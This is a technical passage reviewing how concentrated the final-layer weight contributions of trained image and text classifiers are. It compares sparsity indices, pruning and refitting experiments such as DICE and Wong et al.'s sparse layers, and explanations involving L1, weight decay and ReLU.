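The largest share doesn't reflect how the remaining contributions are distributed. It is 65% for both (6, 3.2, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), although the first list has two nonzero contributions and the second has five. The effective number differs only slightly, from 1.83 for the first list to 2.20 for the second, because squaring gives the largest values most of the influence. The Gini index falls from 0.66 to 0.45. It weights contributions by rank, so small ones affect it more than they affect the effective number.

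Counting the nonzero contributions treats a tiny value like a huge one, which is why Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, reject that count for noisy data. Counting only the values above a threshold makes the answer depend on the threshold.

They compare fifteen measures using six criteria, four of which come from economics:

- Taking from a large value and giving to a smaller one, without reversing their order, should lower the index ("Robin Hood").
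- Multiplying all values by the same positive number should leave it unchanged ("Scaling").
- Adding the same amount to all values should lower it, unless they are all equal ("Rising Tide").
- Duplicating the whole list should leave it unchanged ("Cloning").
- Making one value ever larger should eventually raise it ("Bill Gates").
- Adding zeros should raise it ("Babies").

Only the Gini index passes all six. The Hoyer index fails only Cloning, which Hurley and Rickard call arguable for some applications.

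The effective number is the inverse square of another measure on Hurley and Rickard's list, the square root of the summed squares divided by the sum. They report that this ratio fails Rising Tide, but that must be a mistake. They also prove that the Hoyer index passes, and for a fixed number of values that index rises and falls with the ratio, so the ratio must pass too. In their own test case, going from (1, 3, 5) to (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) raises the effective number from 2.31 to 2.46, which means concentration falls, as the criterion requires.

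The effective number fails Cloning and Babies, because duplicating a list doubles the effective number and adding zeros leaves it unchanged. This is reasonable behaviour for a count. If 20 equal contributions make up a logit and all others are zero, the effective number is 20 whether the layer has 512 units or 2,048, but the Gini index rises from 0.96 to 0.99 and the Hoyer index from 0.84 to 0.92. The question "Do a few weights decide?" is about a count, so the effective number fits it best.

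Dividing the effective number by the number of units gives a share, and one minus that share passes all six criteria. So does a newer family of indices in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025). The criteria are good for ruling out poor measures, but the Gini index isn't the only measure that passes them.

All of these indices ignore sign, because Hurley and Rickard require a sparsity measure to use only magnitudes. Contributions of 6, 2, −1 and 0.2 therefore count the same as 6, 2, 1 and 0.2, although the first list adds up to 7.2 and the second to 9.2. Dividing by the signed sum would be worse, because shares can exceed 100%. Unit 2, for example, contributes 3 points to a margin of 2.4, a share of 125%, and shares can grow without limit when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A paper can avoid the problem by also reporting the positive and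 negative contributions separately.

### Keeping only the top weights

A large share of the sum doesn't guarantee that a contribution is enough to produce the prediction. To test whether it is, one can keep the top p% of the classifier weights, set the rest to zero, and measure the remaining accuracy. Sun and Li designed DICE for OOD detection, but it provides a version of this test. In DICE, p is instead the share of weights dropped, so p = 0.9 in the CIFAR-10 DenseNet means keeping 342 of 3,420 weights.

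Two details of their ranking affect what the test measures. They rank the whole contribution matrix at once, so the 342 weights average about 34 per class, but a class with small contributions may keep far fewer. They also rank by signed value, so they first remove the weights with the most negative average contributions, which can be large in size. In the five-unit example, dropping the lowest contribution to A removes the −1, the third largest in size, and raises the logit from 7.2 to 8.2. Ranking by absolute value would keep the −1 longer.

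This test measures sufficiency, meaning whether the kept weights can produce the prediction on their own. Setting the top weights to zero and keeping the rest measures necessity. The two results can differ, as we can see by keeping or removing whole units in the five-unit example. Unit 1 alone gives logits of 6 for A and 5.6 for B, so it is sufficient for predicting A, but it isn't necessary because the other four units also predict A. Unit 2 is both sufficient and necessary. A unit can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, if two units each add 3 to A's logit and B has a bias of 4, A wins 6 to 4 with both units but loses 3 to 4 with either one alone.

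If a network stays accurate with only 10% of its weights, the other 90% are dispensable. But the network may not depend on that particular 10%, because a different 10% might work just as well. Showing that a few weights drive predictions therefore requires testing the network both with only those weights kept and with only those weights removed. Melander and colleagues ran both tests on selected hidden channels of ResNet-50, comparing the effect on the target class with the effect on a randomly chosen other class.

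Sufficiency for a single prediction is also easy to achieve. Unit 4 alone gives logits of 0.2 and 0, which is enough to predict A. The test becomes informative when it covers many images and classes and includes a control that keeps the same number of randomly chosen weights. Sun and Li include random and lowest-ranked selections in their detection experiments, and an accuracy test needs them too.

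### Averaging changes the answer

Suppose a network has two units whose contributions are (10, 0) on one image and (0, 10) on another. Each logit depends on a single weight, so the effective number is 1 for each image. Averaging the contributions gives (5, 5), which has an effective number of 2 and so hides the concentration in each image.

Averaging can also create concentration. Contributions of (5, 3) on one image and (5, −3) on another each have an effective number of 1.88, but their average, (5, 0), has an effective number of 1. This requires a contribution to change sign between images, which can't happen for a single logit in a ResNet because the network's features are never negative. It can happen when one measures features relative to their averages, or measures margins and the runner-up class varies.

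When each weight's contribution keeps the same sign across images, the contributions on at least one image must be at least as concentrated as the averaged contributions. Xu and Yang's averaged plots for ResNets are therefore more likely to understate the concentration on individual images than to exaggerate it. This supports their claim, although the tall bars may still belong to units that are active on nearly every image.

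The papers differ in what they average over and in what they use the averages for.

| Source | Images behind the number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Li | All training images, from every class | Choosing which weights to keep |
| Xu and Yang, 2025 | Training images of the weight's own class | Dropping weights, and testing single inputs for unusually high contributions |
| Xu and Yang, 2026 | One image at a time, with a cap estimated over the training set | Capping contributions |
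| Xu and Yang, 2026 | ID test set | Sorted plots |

Averaging contributions over all images instead of one class's images can reverse the ranking of two units. Suppose one unit has a feature of 4 on airplanes and 0 on everything else, with a weight of 1.5 for "airplane". A second unit has a feature of 1 on every image and a weight of 1 for the same class. Over airplane images, their average contributions are 6 and 1, so the class average would rank the first unit higher. Over all ten CIFAR-10 classes in equal numbers, the averages are 0.6 and 1, so Sun and Li's average would rank the second unit higher.

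In their 2025 method, ITP, Xu and Yang measure how unusual a contribution is for its weight by dividing the contribution's distance from the class average by the standard deviation over that class. They assume the contributions are roughly normally distributed. However, their illustration for an "airplane" weight uses activations from before the ReLU, which can be negative, whereas a weight's contributions to the logit can't change sign.

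For each training image, Xu and Yang (2026) find the value that separates the top ρ percent of its contributions from the rest. They use a running average of these values as the cap. This avoids the problem of averaging the contributions first, but the cap doesn't measure concentration either, because even a list of nearly equal numbers has a top ρ percent.

To estimate how many weights a typical prediction uses, we can compute the effective number for each image and average the results. If we instead average the contributions across images and then compute the effective number once, the result also depends on whether the same weights contribute each time. If the first figure is 10 and the second is 100, a typical prediction uses few weights, but those weights differ between images. Both figures must be low to support the claim that the same few weights dominate the classifier.

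### What a paper should report

A concentration figure is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the following details:

- Target: a single logit or the margin between the top two classes.
- Baseline: zero or the average feature. In the five-unit example, switching from zero to the averages lowers the effective number for A's logit from 2.06 to 1.69.
- Averaging: which images, and whether the authors averaged the contributions or the index.
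- Index: the effective number together with the number of units, and a keep-the-top test if the claim is about what the network needs.
- Null model: the same index after shuffling the weights among the units, and in the untrained network.
- Spread across inputs: the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles, separately for correct predictions, errors and OOD images. A low median on correctly classified images would say little about OOD images that receive high confidence, and those are the ones Xu and Yang's explanation is about.

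## How concentrated are contributions in trained networks?

A few weights can be enough for many of a network's predictions without being the only ones that matter. Sun and Li dropped 90% of the last layer's weights in two trained networks and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) removed the ten largest weights of every class from an ImageNet network, and the network still classified 55% of the images correctly.

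### What the sorted curves show

Xu and Yang start with the "airplane" class in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then plot sorted average contributions for three architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet-101) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet). They conclude that a small subset of classifier weights commonly dominates the predictions of modern networks, but they don't report how large that subset is. Neither they nor Sun and Li give an index of concentration, so we can't tell from the plots whether contributions are more concentrated in trained networks than they would be with random weights.

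The curves are more useful for comparing two networks of the same kind than for judging one alone, because chance affects both curves in much the same way. Xu and Yang also plot the contributions of networks trained with and without their cap. They report that the cap spreads the contributions over more weights, but again give no number.

In Xu and Yang's example, unfamiliar images trigger some of the dominant weights, while in Sun and Li's, a sizeable share of the units contribute noise. Each description may be right for its own network, but neither paper measures how often its pattern occurs.

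### Accuracy after dropping most of the weights

Sun and Li's accuracy figures are more informative than the curves. Sun and Li ranked all classifier weights by average contribution, set all but the top share to zero, and measured accuracy on familiar images. They used a DenseNet-101 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Weights kept | Per class, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Per class, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
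|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 342 | 94.50% | 2,048 | 75.20% |
| Top 90% | 308 | 94.33% | 1,843 | 73.38% |
| Top 70% | 239 | 94.35% | 1,434 | 73.57% |
| Top 50% | 171 | 94.35% | 1,024 | 73.80% |
| Top 30% | 103 | 94.35% | 614 | 73.82% |
| Top 10% | 34 | 94.38% | 205 | 73.36% |
| Top 1% | 3.4 | 60.81% | 20 | 63.28% |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the weights per class from 342 to an average of 34 lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, reducing them from 2,048 to an average of 205 lowered accuracy by 1.84 points.

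When Sun and Li dropped weights, nearly all of the loss in ImageNet accuracy came from the first tenth. They ranked weights by signed average contribution, so this tenth contains the most negative ones, which count against a class. The ResNet-50's accuracy evidently depends on them to some extent. Dropping the next 80%, about 1.6 million weights, made almost no difference to accuracy.

With only 1% of the weights, accuracy fell sharply on both datasets, but this result may understate what a few weights per class can do. In *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements*, Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues (2024) point out that a single ranking across all classes can leave a class with no weights. That class's logit then equals its bias on every image, and the network may never predict it. On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 34 weights for ten classes. If three classes lost all their weights and the network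 never predicted them, accuracy could not exceed 70%.

Lakkapragada and colleagues' solution, DICE-COL, ranks the weights within each class, so every class keeps the same number. They tested it only on OOD detection, where it helped most on CIFAR-10. Averaging over all training images may also hurt accuracy at the 1% level, because it undervalues a unit that is active for only one class.

Sun and Li's table shows that the top tenth of the weights is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because the table doesn't include the accuracy for a random tenth or for the network without its top tenth.

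### How many weights are idle?

Most of the weights dropped from the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's classifier seem to have contributed little. Stable accuracy alone would not show this, because the remaining weights can make up for the loss of useful ones. But the average FPR95 on unfamiliar images also barely changed. It was 21.75% with the top 70% of the weights and 21.76% with the top 50%, 30% or 10%. The energy score depends on every logit, so we would expect at least small changes in this figure if the dropped contributions had been sizeable. About 60% of the weights in this layer, those between the top 10% and the top 70%, therefore appear to contribute almost nothing.

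In another experiment, Sun and Li removed whole units from the same DenseNet, beginning with those whose weights were smallest overall. The average FPR95 stayed at 26.55%, and it changed by less than 0.1 points on each of the six OOD datasets. Their setup implies that they removed 90% of the units, which would leave 34 of 342. If the removed units had contributed almost nothing, the effective number for a logit could hardly exceed 34. Random weights and features would give about 69, so the DenseNet's contributions would be clearly more concentrated than chance.

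This evidence is indirect. Removing a unit that adds the same amount on every image could also leave the detection error unchanged. The result for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet was similar (68.45% before and 68.48% after), but 34 units would then have to separate 100 classes. That would be surprising, so it would help to see the accuracy too.

In the ImageNet ResNet-50, by contrast, removing 70% of the units in the same way raised the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 90.80%. Even if the CIFAR DenseNets have many idle units, larger networks trained on harder tasks may not.

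### Removing the largest weights

Wong and colleagues ranked each class's features by the size of their weights. They then measured accuracy with only the top five or ten features, and again with only the remaining ones.

Their networks include ResNet-50s for ImageNet and for Places-10, a set of scene photographs in ten classes. One of the ImageNet networks was trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it. They also tested versions of BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector of 768 features. A linear layer uses these features to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive.

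| Network and task | Size of top group | All features | Top group only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Wider network, ImageNet | 10 | 77.1% | 72.4% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 10 | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 5 | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
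| BERT, toxic comments | 5 | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| BERT, insults | 5 | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the first row, the network retains 79% of its accuracy when it uses only ten features per class, or half a percent of the total. This is strong evidence of concentration, since guessing would be right only once in a thousand images. Removing the same ten features lowers accuracy by almost 19 points, so the other 2,038 can't fully replace them, though the network still retains 75% of its accuracy. The top ten have far more influence than their number would suggest, but other features also drive the predictions.

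On Places-10, the top ten features per class match the full layer's accuracy on their own, and the remaining features on their own lose only about two points. The information needed to tell the ten scenes apart is therefore present at least twice in the feature vector. Testing only the top weights would have made the layer appear to depend on just ten features per class.

On ImageNet, the role of the top ten also varies between networks trained on the same images. In the wider network, the top ten alone keep 94% of the accuracy, and removing them loses 37% of it. In the network with adversarial training, the top ten alone keep only 47%, but removing them still loses 43%, so that network relies heavily on both the top ten and the rest. We can't attribute these differences to width or adversarial training in general, because the comparison includes only one network of each kind.

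These results probably understate the importance of ten well-chosen weights, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its contribution. Ranking weights by their average contribution over each class's own images would be a fairer test. Sun and Li kept the top 1% of weights ranked by contribution, an average of 20 per class, in a different ResNet-50 and got 63% accuracy. Together, the two experiments suggest that somewhere between 20 and 205 weights per class are enough to come within two points of full accuracy on ImageNet.

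Of the BERT classifiers, the one for film reviews contradicts the claim most clearly. Its five largest weights per class are nearly useless on their own, and removing them has almost no effect. The classifier for insults is harder to interpret because both groups score exactly 50% on a test set with equal numbers of insults and harmless comments, the same score a classifier would get by giving every comment the same answer. This probably happens because zeroing a group of features removes a nearly constant amount across comments, which shifts every score in the same direction. Replacing the features with their averages would avoid this problem.

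Results from a two-class BERT classifier also may not carry over to a language model that generates text, because that model's output layer scores every token in a large vocabulary.

Xu and Yang ran a milder test of whether a network needs its largest contributions. They capped the contributions in a ResNet-18 only at test time, after ordinary training on CIFAR-100. With the setting they chose for this dataset, the cap applies to about the top 0.5% of an image's contributions, or 256 of 51,200. Accuracy fell from 77.25% to 76.94%, so the predictions don't depend much on how far the largest contributions exceed the others. The test doesn't show what would happen if those contributions were removed, since they are still among the largest after capping.

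### Refitting the last layer to use few features

Wong and colleagues' main experiment asks how few features a classifier can use if it learns to do so. They leave the earlier layers alone and train a new last layer on the same features, minimising

error + λ [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw²]

The first penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, can push weights to exactly zero. The second discourages very large weights and tends to keep groups of similar features together. λ sets the strength of the penalties, and α sets the balance between them. This method, the elastic net, produces a series of layers, from one that uses no features to one that uses nearly all. Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within five points of the best.

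On ImageNet, they report that an accurate layer needs only about 20 of the 2,048 features per class. The layer they selected for the ResNet-50 reached 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the original. For toxic comments, fewer than ten features per class were enough, and on insults the refitted layer scored 77.1%, compared with 72.7% for the original.

These results show what the features make possible, which can differ from what the original layer does. Suppose ten units carry the same signal. On some image, each has a feature of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so each contributes 1 to a logit of 10. A new layer could get the same logit from just one of these units by giving it a weight of 5. The effective number is 10 in the original layer and 1 in the new one, although both always make the same prediction.

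Wong and colleagues' ImageNet results show a difference of this kind in a real network.

| Last layer of the ResNet-50 | All features | Top ten only | Others only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Refitted | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

Both layers use the same features and have similar accuracy, but only the refitted layer depends almost entirely on its top ten. The comparison is imperfect because refitting first rescales every feature to have an average of zero and the same spread. Dropping a feature from the refitted layer therefore sets it to its average, and the size of its weight is a better guide to its importance than in the other layer. This alone seems unlikely to explain the 44-point gap in the last column.

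The refitted layer can depend heavily on a single feature. Wong and colleagues found they could correct more than 30% of its ImageNet errors by setting one feature to zero. They don't report this figure for the original layer, so we don't know how much of the dependence comes from the refitting.

Findings about the refitted layer apply only partly to the original, which responds to the same features but less strongly. In the film review classifier, Wong and colleagues picked a feature that the refitted layer used and replaced a positive word with a negative one linked to the same feature. This reversed the refitted layer's prediction in 73% of cases and the original's in 52%. In another test, they added the word "christianity" to toxic comments. The refitted layer of one BERT model then classified 74% of them as harmless, and the original layer 62%.

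They also showed people five features that a layer used for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time for a refitted ImageNet layer, which used about 39 features per class, and 36% of the time for the original layer. Guessing would give 33%. The lower score could mean that the original layer uses many more features than the five shown, or that people find its features harder to recognise.

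Xu and Yang's capped training works in the other direction, changing the whole network to spread contributions over more weights. Accuracy also stays about the same, at 94.91% instead of 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and 77.70% instead of 77.25% on CIFAR-100. If their reading of the plots is right, a classifier can perform equally well with contributions that are more or less concentrated than usual, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how concentrated they are.

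Xu and Yang also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis in support of their observation. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could reach similar accuracy if trained by itself. Like the refitted layers, the hypothesis concerns what a small set of weights can be trained to do. It doesn't establish how much each weight in the trained large network contributes to the logits.

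### Sensitivity in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) measures how unevenly sensitivity, rather than contribution, is distributed across weights. A weight's sensitivity is how strongly the energy score responds to a small change in that weight, averaged over the training images. In the last layers of a ResNet-50 and of ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, most sensitivities are small and a few are much larger. The largest is more than 200 times the smallest and nearly 20 times the average.

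The gradient of the energy score with respect to W_ik is p_k(x) h_i(x), the probability of class k times the feature, while the weight's contribution is W_ik h_i(x). The two can differ greatly. In the five-unit example, unit 1 contributes almost equally to A's logit (6) and B's (5.6), but A has a probability of 92% and B has 8%, so the gradients for the two weights are 3.67 and 0.33.

On most training images, a well-trained network gives nearly all the probability to one class. The weights of the other classes then have a sensitivity close to zero, even if they contribute a lot to their own logits. The average sensitivity of W_ik over ImageNet mostly reflects how active unit i is on images of class k.

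A sensitivity near zero therefore indicates a small contribution, at least in the ResNet-50, where features can't be negative. If a unit is almost always off when the network predicts a class, its weight can't contribute much to that class's winning logit. The paper finds more such weights in ResNet-50 than in ViT-B/16. A high sensitivity is less informative, because a strongly active unit may have a tiny weight for the class.

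The ratios also imply less concentration than they might seem to. The ratio of the largest value to the smallest is a poor measure of concentration because the smallest can be arbitrarily close to zero. The ratio of the largest to the average is more useful because the effective number of weights is at least the total number divided by this ratio. This follows because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest value times the sum. With a ratio of 20, the effective number is at least 5% of the weights. That is at least 102,400 of 2,048,000 for the ResNet-50, or an average of 102 per class, and at least 38 of 768 per class for ViT-B/16.

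A layer of this size would also have a large maximum by chance. Among two million independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest is typically about 15 times the average, yet the effective number is half the number of draws. The published ratios are therefore compatible with sensitivity spread over much of the layer.

### Hidden layers

Melander and colleagues studied earlier layers, measuring how much each hidden channel of a ResNet-50 contributes to the top logit. These contributions had a higher Hoyer index than the channels' activations, and their index rose with depth. The researchers conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each classification.

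The Hoyer index rises with depth partly because the layers get wider. ResNet-50 blocks output 256 channels early in the network and 2,048 in the last part. An effective number of 50 gives an index of 0.60 with 256 channels and 0.86 with 2,048. If the effective number grew in proportion to the width, to 400, the index would fall slightly to 0.57. A large rise in the index therefore means that contributions are concentrated in a smaller share of the channels, but the number of those channels could stay the same or even grow.

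Melander and colleagues also looked at how positive and negative contributions are divided among channels. In early layers, a channel that makes large positive contributions to the prediction at some positions in the image tends to make equally large negative ones at others. In later layers, the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions are less closely related, and more channels contribute mainly in one direction. At the pooled features, where the baseline is zero, the sign of the weight determines the sign of the contribution, so each channel contributes to a given class in only one direction.

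To find channels that act together, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The autoencoder describes the contributions on each image as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. Each mode gives every channel a weighting. Although the autoencoder never saw the class labels, many modes were active mainly on images of one class.

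They then used the modes to choose which channels to remove or keep. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. In the last blocks, which have 2,048 channels, 2% would be about 41. When they repeated the test over all 1,000 classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer channels with modes based on contributions than with modes based on activations.

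This is good evidence that a class can depend on a small group of channels. It also suggests that different classes depend on different groups, since otherwise performance on the other classes would have dropped too. A network can therefore use few channels for each class but many overall.

The opposite test, which kept only the selected channels, gives weaker evidence. The reduced network classified black widows accurately and failed on other classes, but a network that answered "black widow" for every image would do the same. To show that the selected channels recognise black widows, one would also need to know how often the reduced network gives that answer for other images.

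## Why would training concentrate contributions in few weights?

Xu and Yang attribute the concentration to over-parameterisation (more weights than the task needs), regularisation such as an L1 penalty, and activation functions such as ReLU. They cite earlier work for each cause but don't compare networks that differ in only one of them. They trained their own networks with weight decay, which is an L2 penalty, and their description of the training doesn't mention an L1 penalty. If a penalty concentrated the contributions in these networks, it was therefore weight decay.

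### Surplus units

If a layer has more units than the task requires, some of them can separate the classes well enough to make the training error small. The remaining units then receive only a weak training signal, so they may never contribute much. Xu and Yang cite Sun and Li for this explanation, but Sun and Li varied how many weights they dropped after training and kept the network's width fixed.

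The lottery ticket hypothesis is also only indirect evidence, because it concerns what a small subnetwork could learn by itself. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) did vary the width of their networks, from a quarter of the standard size to four times it. They looked for two kinds of unnecessary units: prunable units, which can be removed with little change in the output, and redundant units, whose activations are linear combinations of other units' activations. Doubling the five-unit example without changing its logits shows that the two kinds affect concentration differently. Casper and colleagues use similar constructions to prove that either kind can appear without the other.

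| Layer | Contributions to A | Effective number | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five units | 6, 2, −1, 0.2, 0 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Copies added with zero weights | The same, plus five zeros | 2.06 | 21% |
| Each weight split equally between unit and copy | 3, 3, 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 4.12 | 41% |
| Large opposite weights on unit and copy | Large values that nearly cancel | About 5.3 | 53% |

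Extra width therefore doesn't necessarily concentrate contributions. It lowers the share of units that matter if the new units contribute nothing, but it raises the effective number of contributing units if the new ones duplicate old ones.

Trained networks can develop both prunable units and redundant ones. Casper and colleagues trained two sets of AlexNets, an early type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The sets differed only in the size of the random initial weights. In one set, wider networks kept more of their predictions when random units were removed, which suggests that many of the added units were prunable. In the other set, width affected prunability much less, but the units of the last convolutional layer became more strongly correlated as width increased. In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 networks trained on ImageNet, prunability grew much faster than network size, while redundancy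 grew at about the same rate as size.

The ImageNet result is the best support for the idea that surplus width leaves units idle. However, the test counts how many predictions stay the same after pruning. Removing a unit that adds 5 to every logit would change no predictions, so a prunable unit can still make large contributions.

There is also evidence that surplus units are useful. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network with 32 hidden units fitted every training image, but adding more units kept lowering the error on test images, so the larger networks computed different functions from the small one. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions with small weights over those with few units.

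### Why an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Suppose a logit has to equal 2 and the layer has two units, with features 2 and 1. Any weights that satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 give this logit, and these solutions form a straight line when w₂ is plotted against w₁.

All points with the same L1 penalty form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. As the diamond grows, it first touches the line at the corner (1, 0), so the second weight is zero. Points with the same L2 penalty form a circle, which first touches the line at (0.8, 0.4). With the L1 penalty, the contributions are 2 and 0, and their effective number is 1. With the L2 penalty, they are 1.6 and 0.4, and their effective number is 1.47.

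The slopes of the two penalties also show the difference. The L1 penalty pulls a weight towards zero with the same strength however small the weight is, so a weight that reduces the error too little ends up at zero. The L2 penalty pulls less strongly as the weight shrinks, so the weight usually stops short of zero.

If two units have equal features, the L1 penalty is the same for every way of dividing the logit between them, while the L2 penalty is lowest when they share it equally. An L2 penalty on the last layer therefore tends to spread contributions over similar units when the features are held fixed.

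Wong and colleagues' refitted layers depended far more on their ten largest weights per class than the original layer did. This comparison comes close to a controlled test of L1, since the elastic net used to refit them includes an L1 term. L1 can clearly concentrate contributions, but this doesn't explain concentration in networks trained without it.

### How weight decay can act like an L1 penalty

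Weight decay usually applies to the earlier layers as well, and this can reverse its effect. Consider a hidden unit with incoming weights u and one outgoing weight v. Its contribution to the logit is v · ReLU(u · x). If we multiply u by a positive number a and divide v by a, the contribution stays the same. But the weight decay penalty on this unit becomes

½ (v² / a² + a² ‖u‖²)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. The penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, at a² = |v| / ‖u‖, and its value there is |v| ‖u‖. For example, if ‖u‖ is 4 and v is 1, the penalty is 8.5. Halving u and doubling v makes both lengths 2 and reduces the penalty to 4, with no change in the output.

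The product |v| ‖u‖ also limits the unit's contribution, because ReLU(u · x) is at most ‖u‖ ‖x‖ and the contribution is therefore at most |v| ‖u‖ ‖x‖ in size. After the best rescaling, weight decay thus adds up the units' maximum contributions for an input of length 1. This is an L1 penalty, although the formula for weight decay contains only squares.

Neyshabur and colleagues prove the equivalence for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Weight decay on both layers leads to the same solutions, up to rescaling, as an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights with each unit's incoming weight vector limited to length 1. If the hidden layer is large enough, at least one of the best solutions uses at most n + 1 units, where n is the number of training examples.

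This limit is too weak to matter for an image classifier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem would allow up to 50,001 units, but the last layer of a ResNet-18 receives only 512 features.

The best solution also doesn't have to be concentrated, because splitting a unit into duplicates doesn't increase the penalty. Suppose a unit has ‖u‖ = 2 and v = 2, for a penalty of 4. We can replace it with two identical units, each with u and v divided by √2. Each new unit makes half the original contribution and has a penalty of 2, so the total contribution and penalty are unchanged. The penalty favours few distinct directions in u, but any number of units can share each direction.

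With several classes, the penalty on a unit becomes ‖u‖ times the length of its row of outgoing weights. Neyshabur and colleagues identify this as a group lasso, a penalty that tends to set entire rows to zero. Suppose a unit with ‖u‖ = 1 has weights of 3 for one class and 4 for another. Its penalty is 5, whereas two separate units with the same incoming weights, one for each class, would have a total penalty of 7. Weight decay therefore favors using the same unit for several classes. This can reduce the number of units the classifier uses, but it doesn't particularly favor units with one large weight and many zeros.

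ResNets normalise the channels inside each block and add a shortcut from the block's input before the last ReLU, so we can't rescale a single unit's incoming weights as we can in the small network. The derivation therefore describes a tendency that ResNets may have, but doesn't prove that they have it.

### What adding more L2 shows

Xu and Yang compared their cap with extra L2 regularisation on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 that already had a weight decay of 0.0005. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

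| Added to ordinary training | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.62% | 56.59% | 77.25% |
| L2, strength 0.00001 | 55.84% | 54.93% | 77.32% |
| L2, strength 0.0001 | 55.87% | 54.00% | 77.40% |
| L2, strength 0.001 | 56.54% | 53.93% | 77.60% |
| L2, strength 0.01 | 56.66% | 57.20% | 78.31% |
| L2, strength 0.1 | 63.48% | 65.03% | 76.90% |
| Cap on contributions | 55.21% | 50.59% | 77.70% |

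Moderate extra L2 penalties lowered the far-OOD error by up to 2.7 points, but no setting lowered the near-OOD error. The standard deviation between runs was often one to two points, so the small differences could be chance. Only the strongest penalty clearly made detection worse.

Xu and Yang argue that L2 can't produce a truly denser contribution pattern because it depends only on the weights, not on the features they multiply. But the comparison measures only detection and accuracy, so we don't know whether the contributions became more or less concentrated. The derivations above allow either. An L2 penalty on the last layer alone favours sharing among similar units, while one on all layers can also push units towards zero. To find out which effect is stronger, one would train the same network with several levels of weight decay, including none, and compute the effective number for each.

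### Why units switch off during training

ReLU lets a unit be off and contribute nothing, but by itself it doesn't explain why many units would be off. With random initial weights, a unit's input is positive about as often as it is negative, so roughly half of the units are on.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports how the share of active units changes as transformers train. Each transformer block contains a small two-layer network, with 3,072 hidden ReLU units in the standard model sizes used in the paper. In the language model T5-Base, the share of active units fell during training from about 50% to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 units per layer, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. In the image classifier ViT-B/16, an average of 6.3% were active.

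The active units change from one input to the next. In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of the units were active less than 10% of the time, but none was always off. In such a layer, we expect the effective number to be low for each input and much higher for the averaged contributions.

Li and colleagues also varied the width of T5. Wider models had a smaller share of active units but a larger number of them. Extra width therefore makes activations more concentrated if "few" means a small share of units, but less concentrated if it means a small number.

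They then tested three explanations for the inactive units by changing the training data of a ViT:

- To test whether meaningful labels cause them, they replaced up to 100% of the labels with random ones. Fewer than 10% of the units were active in every layer.
- To test whether the structure of natural images causes them, they trained on images of random pixels. Again, fewer than 10% were active in every layer.
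- To test whether surplus capacity causes them, they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same example twice and couldn't memorise the data. In the middle layers, the active share rose to between about 10% and 20%.

The last experiment comes closest to testing over-parameterisation directly. The network lacked the capacity to fit the data, and its middle layers had more active units than usual but still far fewer than the initial 50%. Surplus capacity may therefore account for part of the sparsity, but not all of it. However, nothing in random labels carries over to new examples, so the best a network can do is give every class the same probability, and switching units off may help with that.

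Li and colleagues suspect that the sparsity comes from the training process itself, and they support this with a calculation for a ReLU layer followed directly by a classifier. If an image belongs to class y, the rate at which the loss changes with an active feature h_i is

Σ_k p_k W_ik − W_iy

At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the labels, so W_iy averages zero. The sum is positive on average because softmax gives more probability to the classes whose logits the unit raises. Suppose a single active unit has a feature of 1 and weights of 1 and −1 for two classes. The probabilities are 88% and 12%, so the sum is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the two classes are equally likely to be correct, the average slope is also 0.76, and training reduces the feature. This lowers the expected loss because the unit favors a class that is no more likely to be correct than the other.

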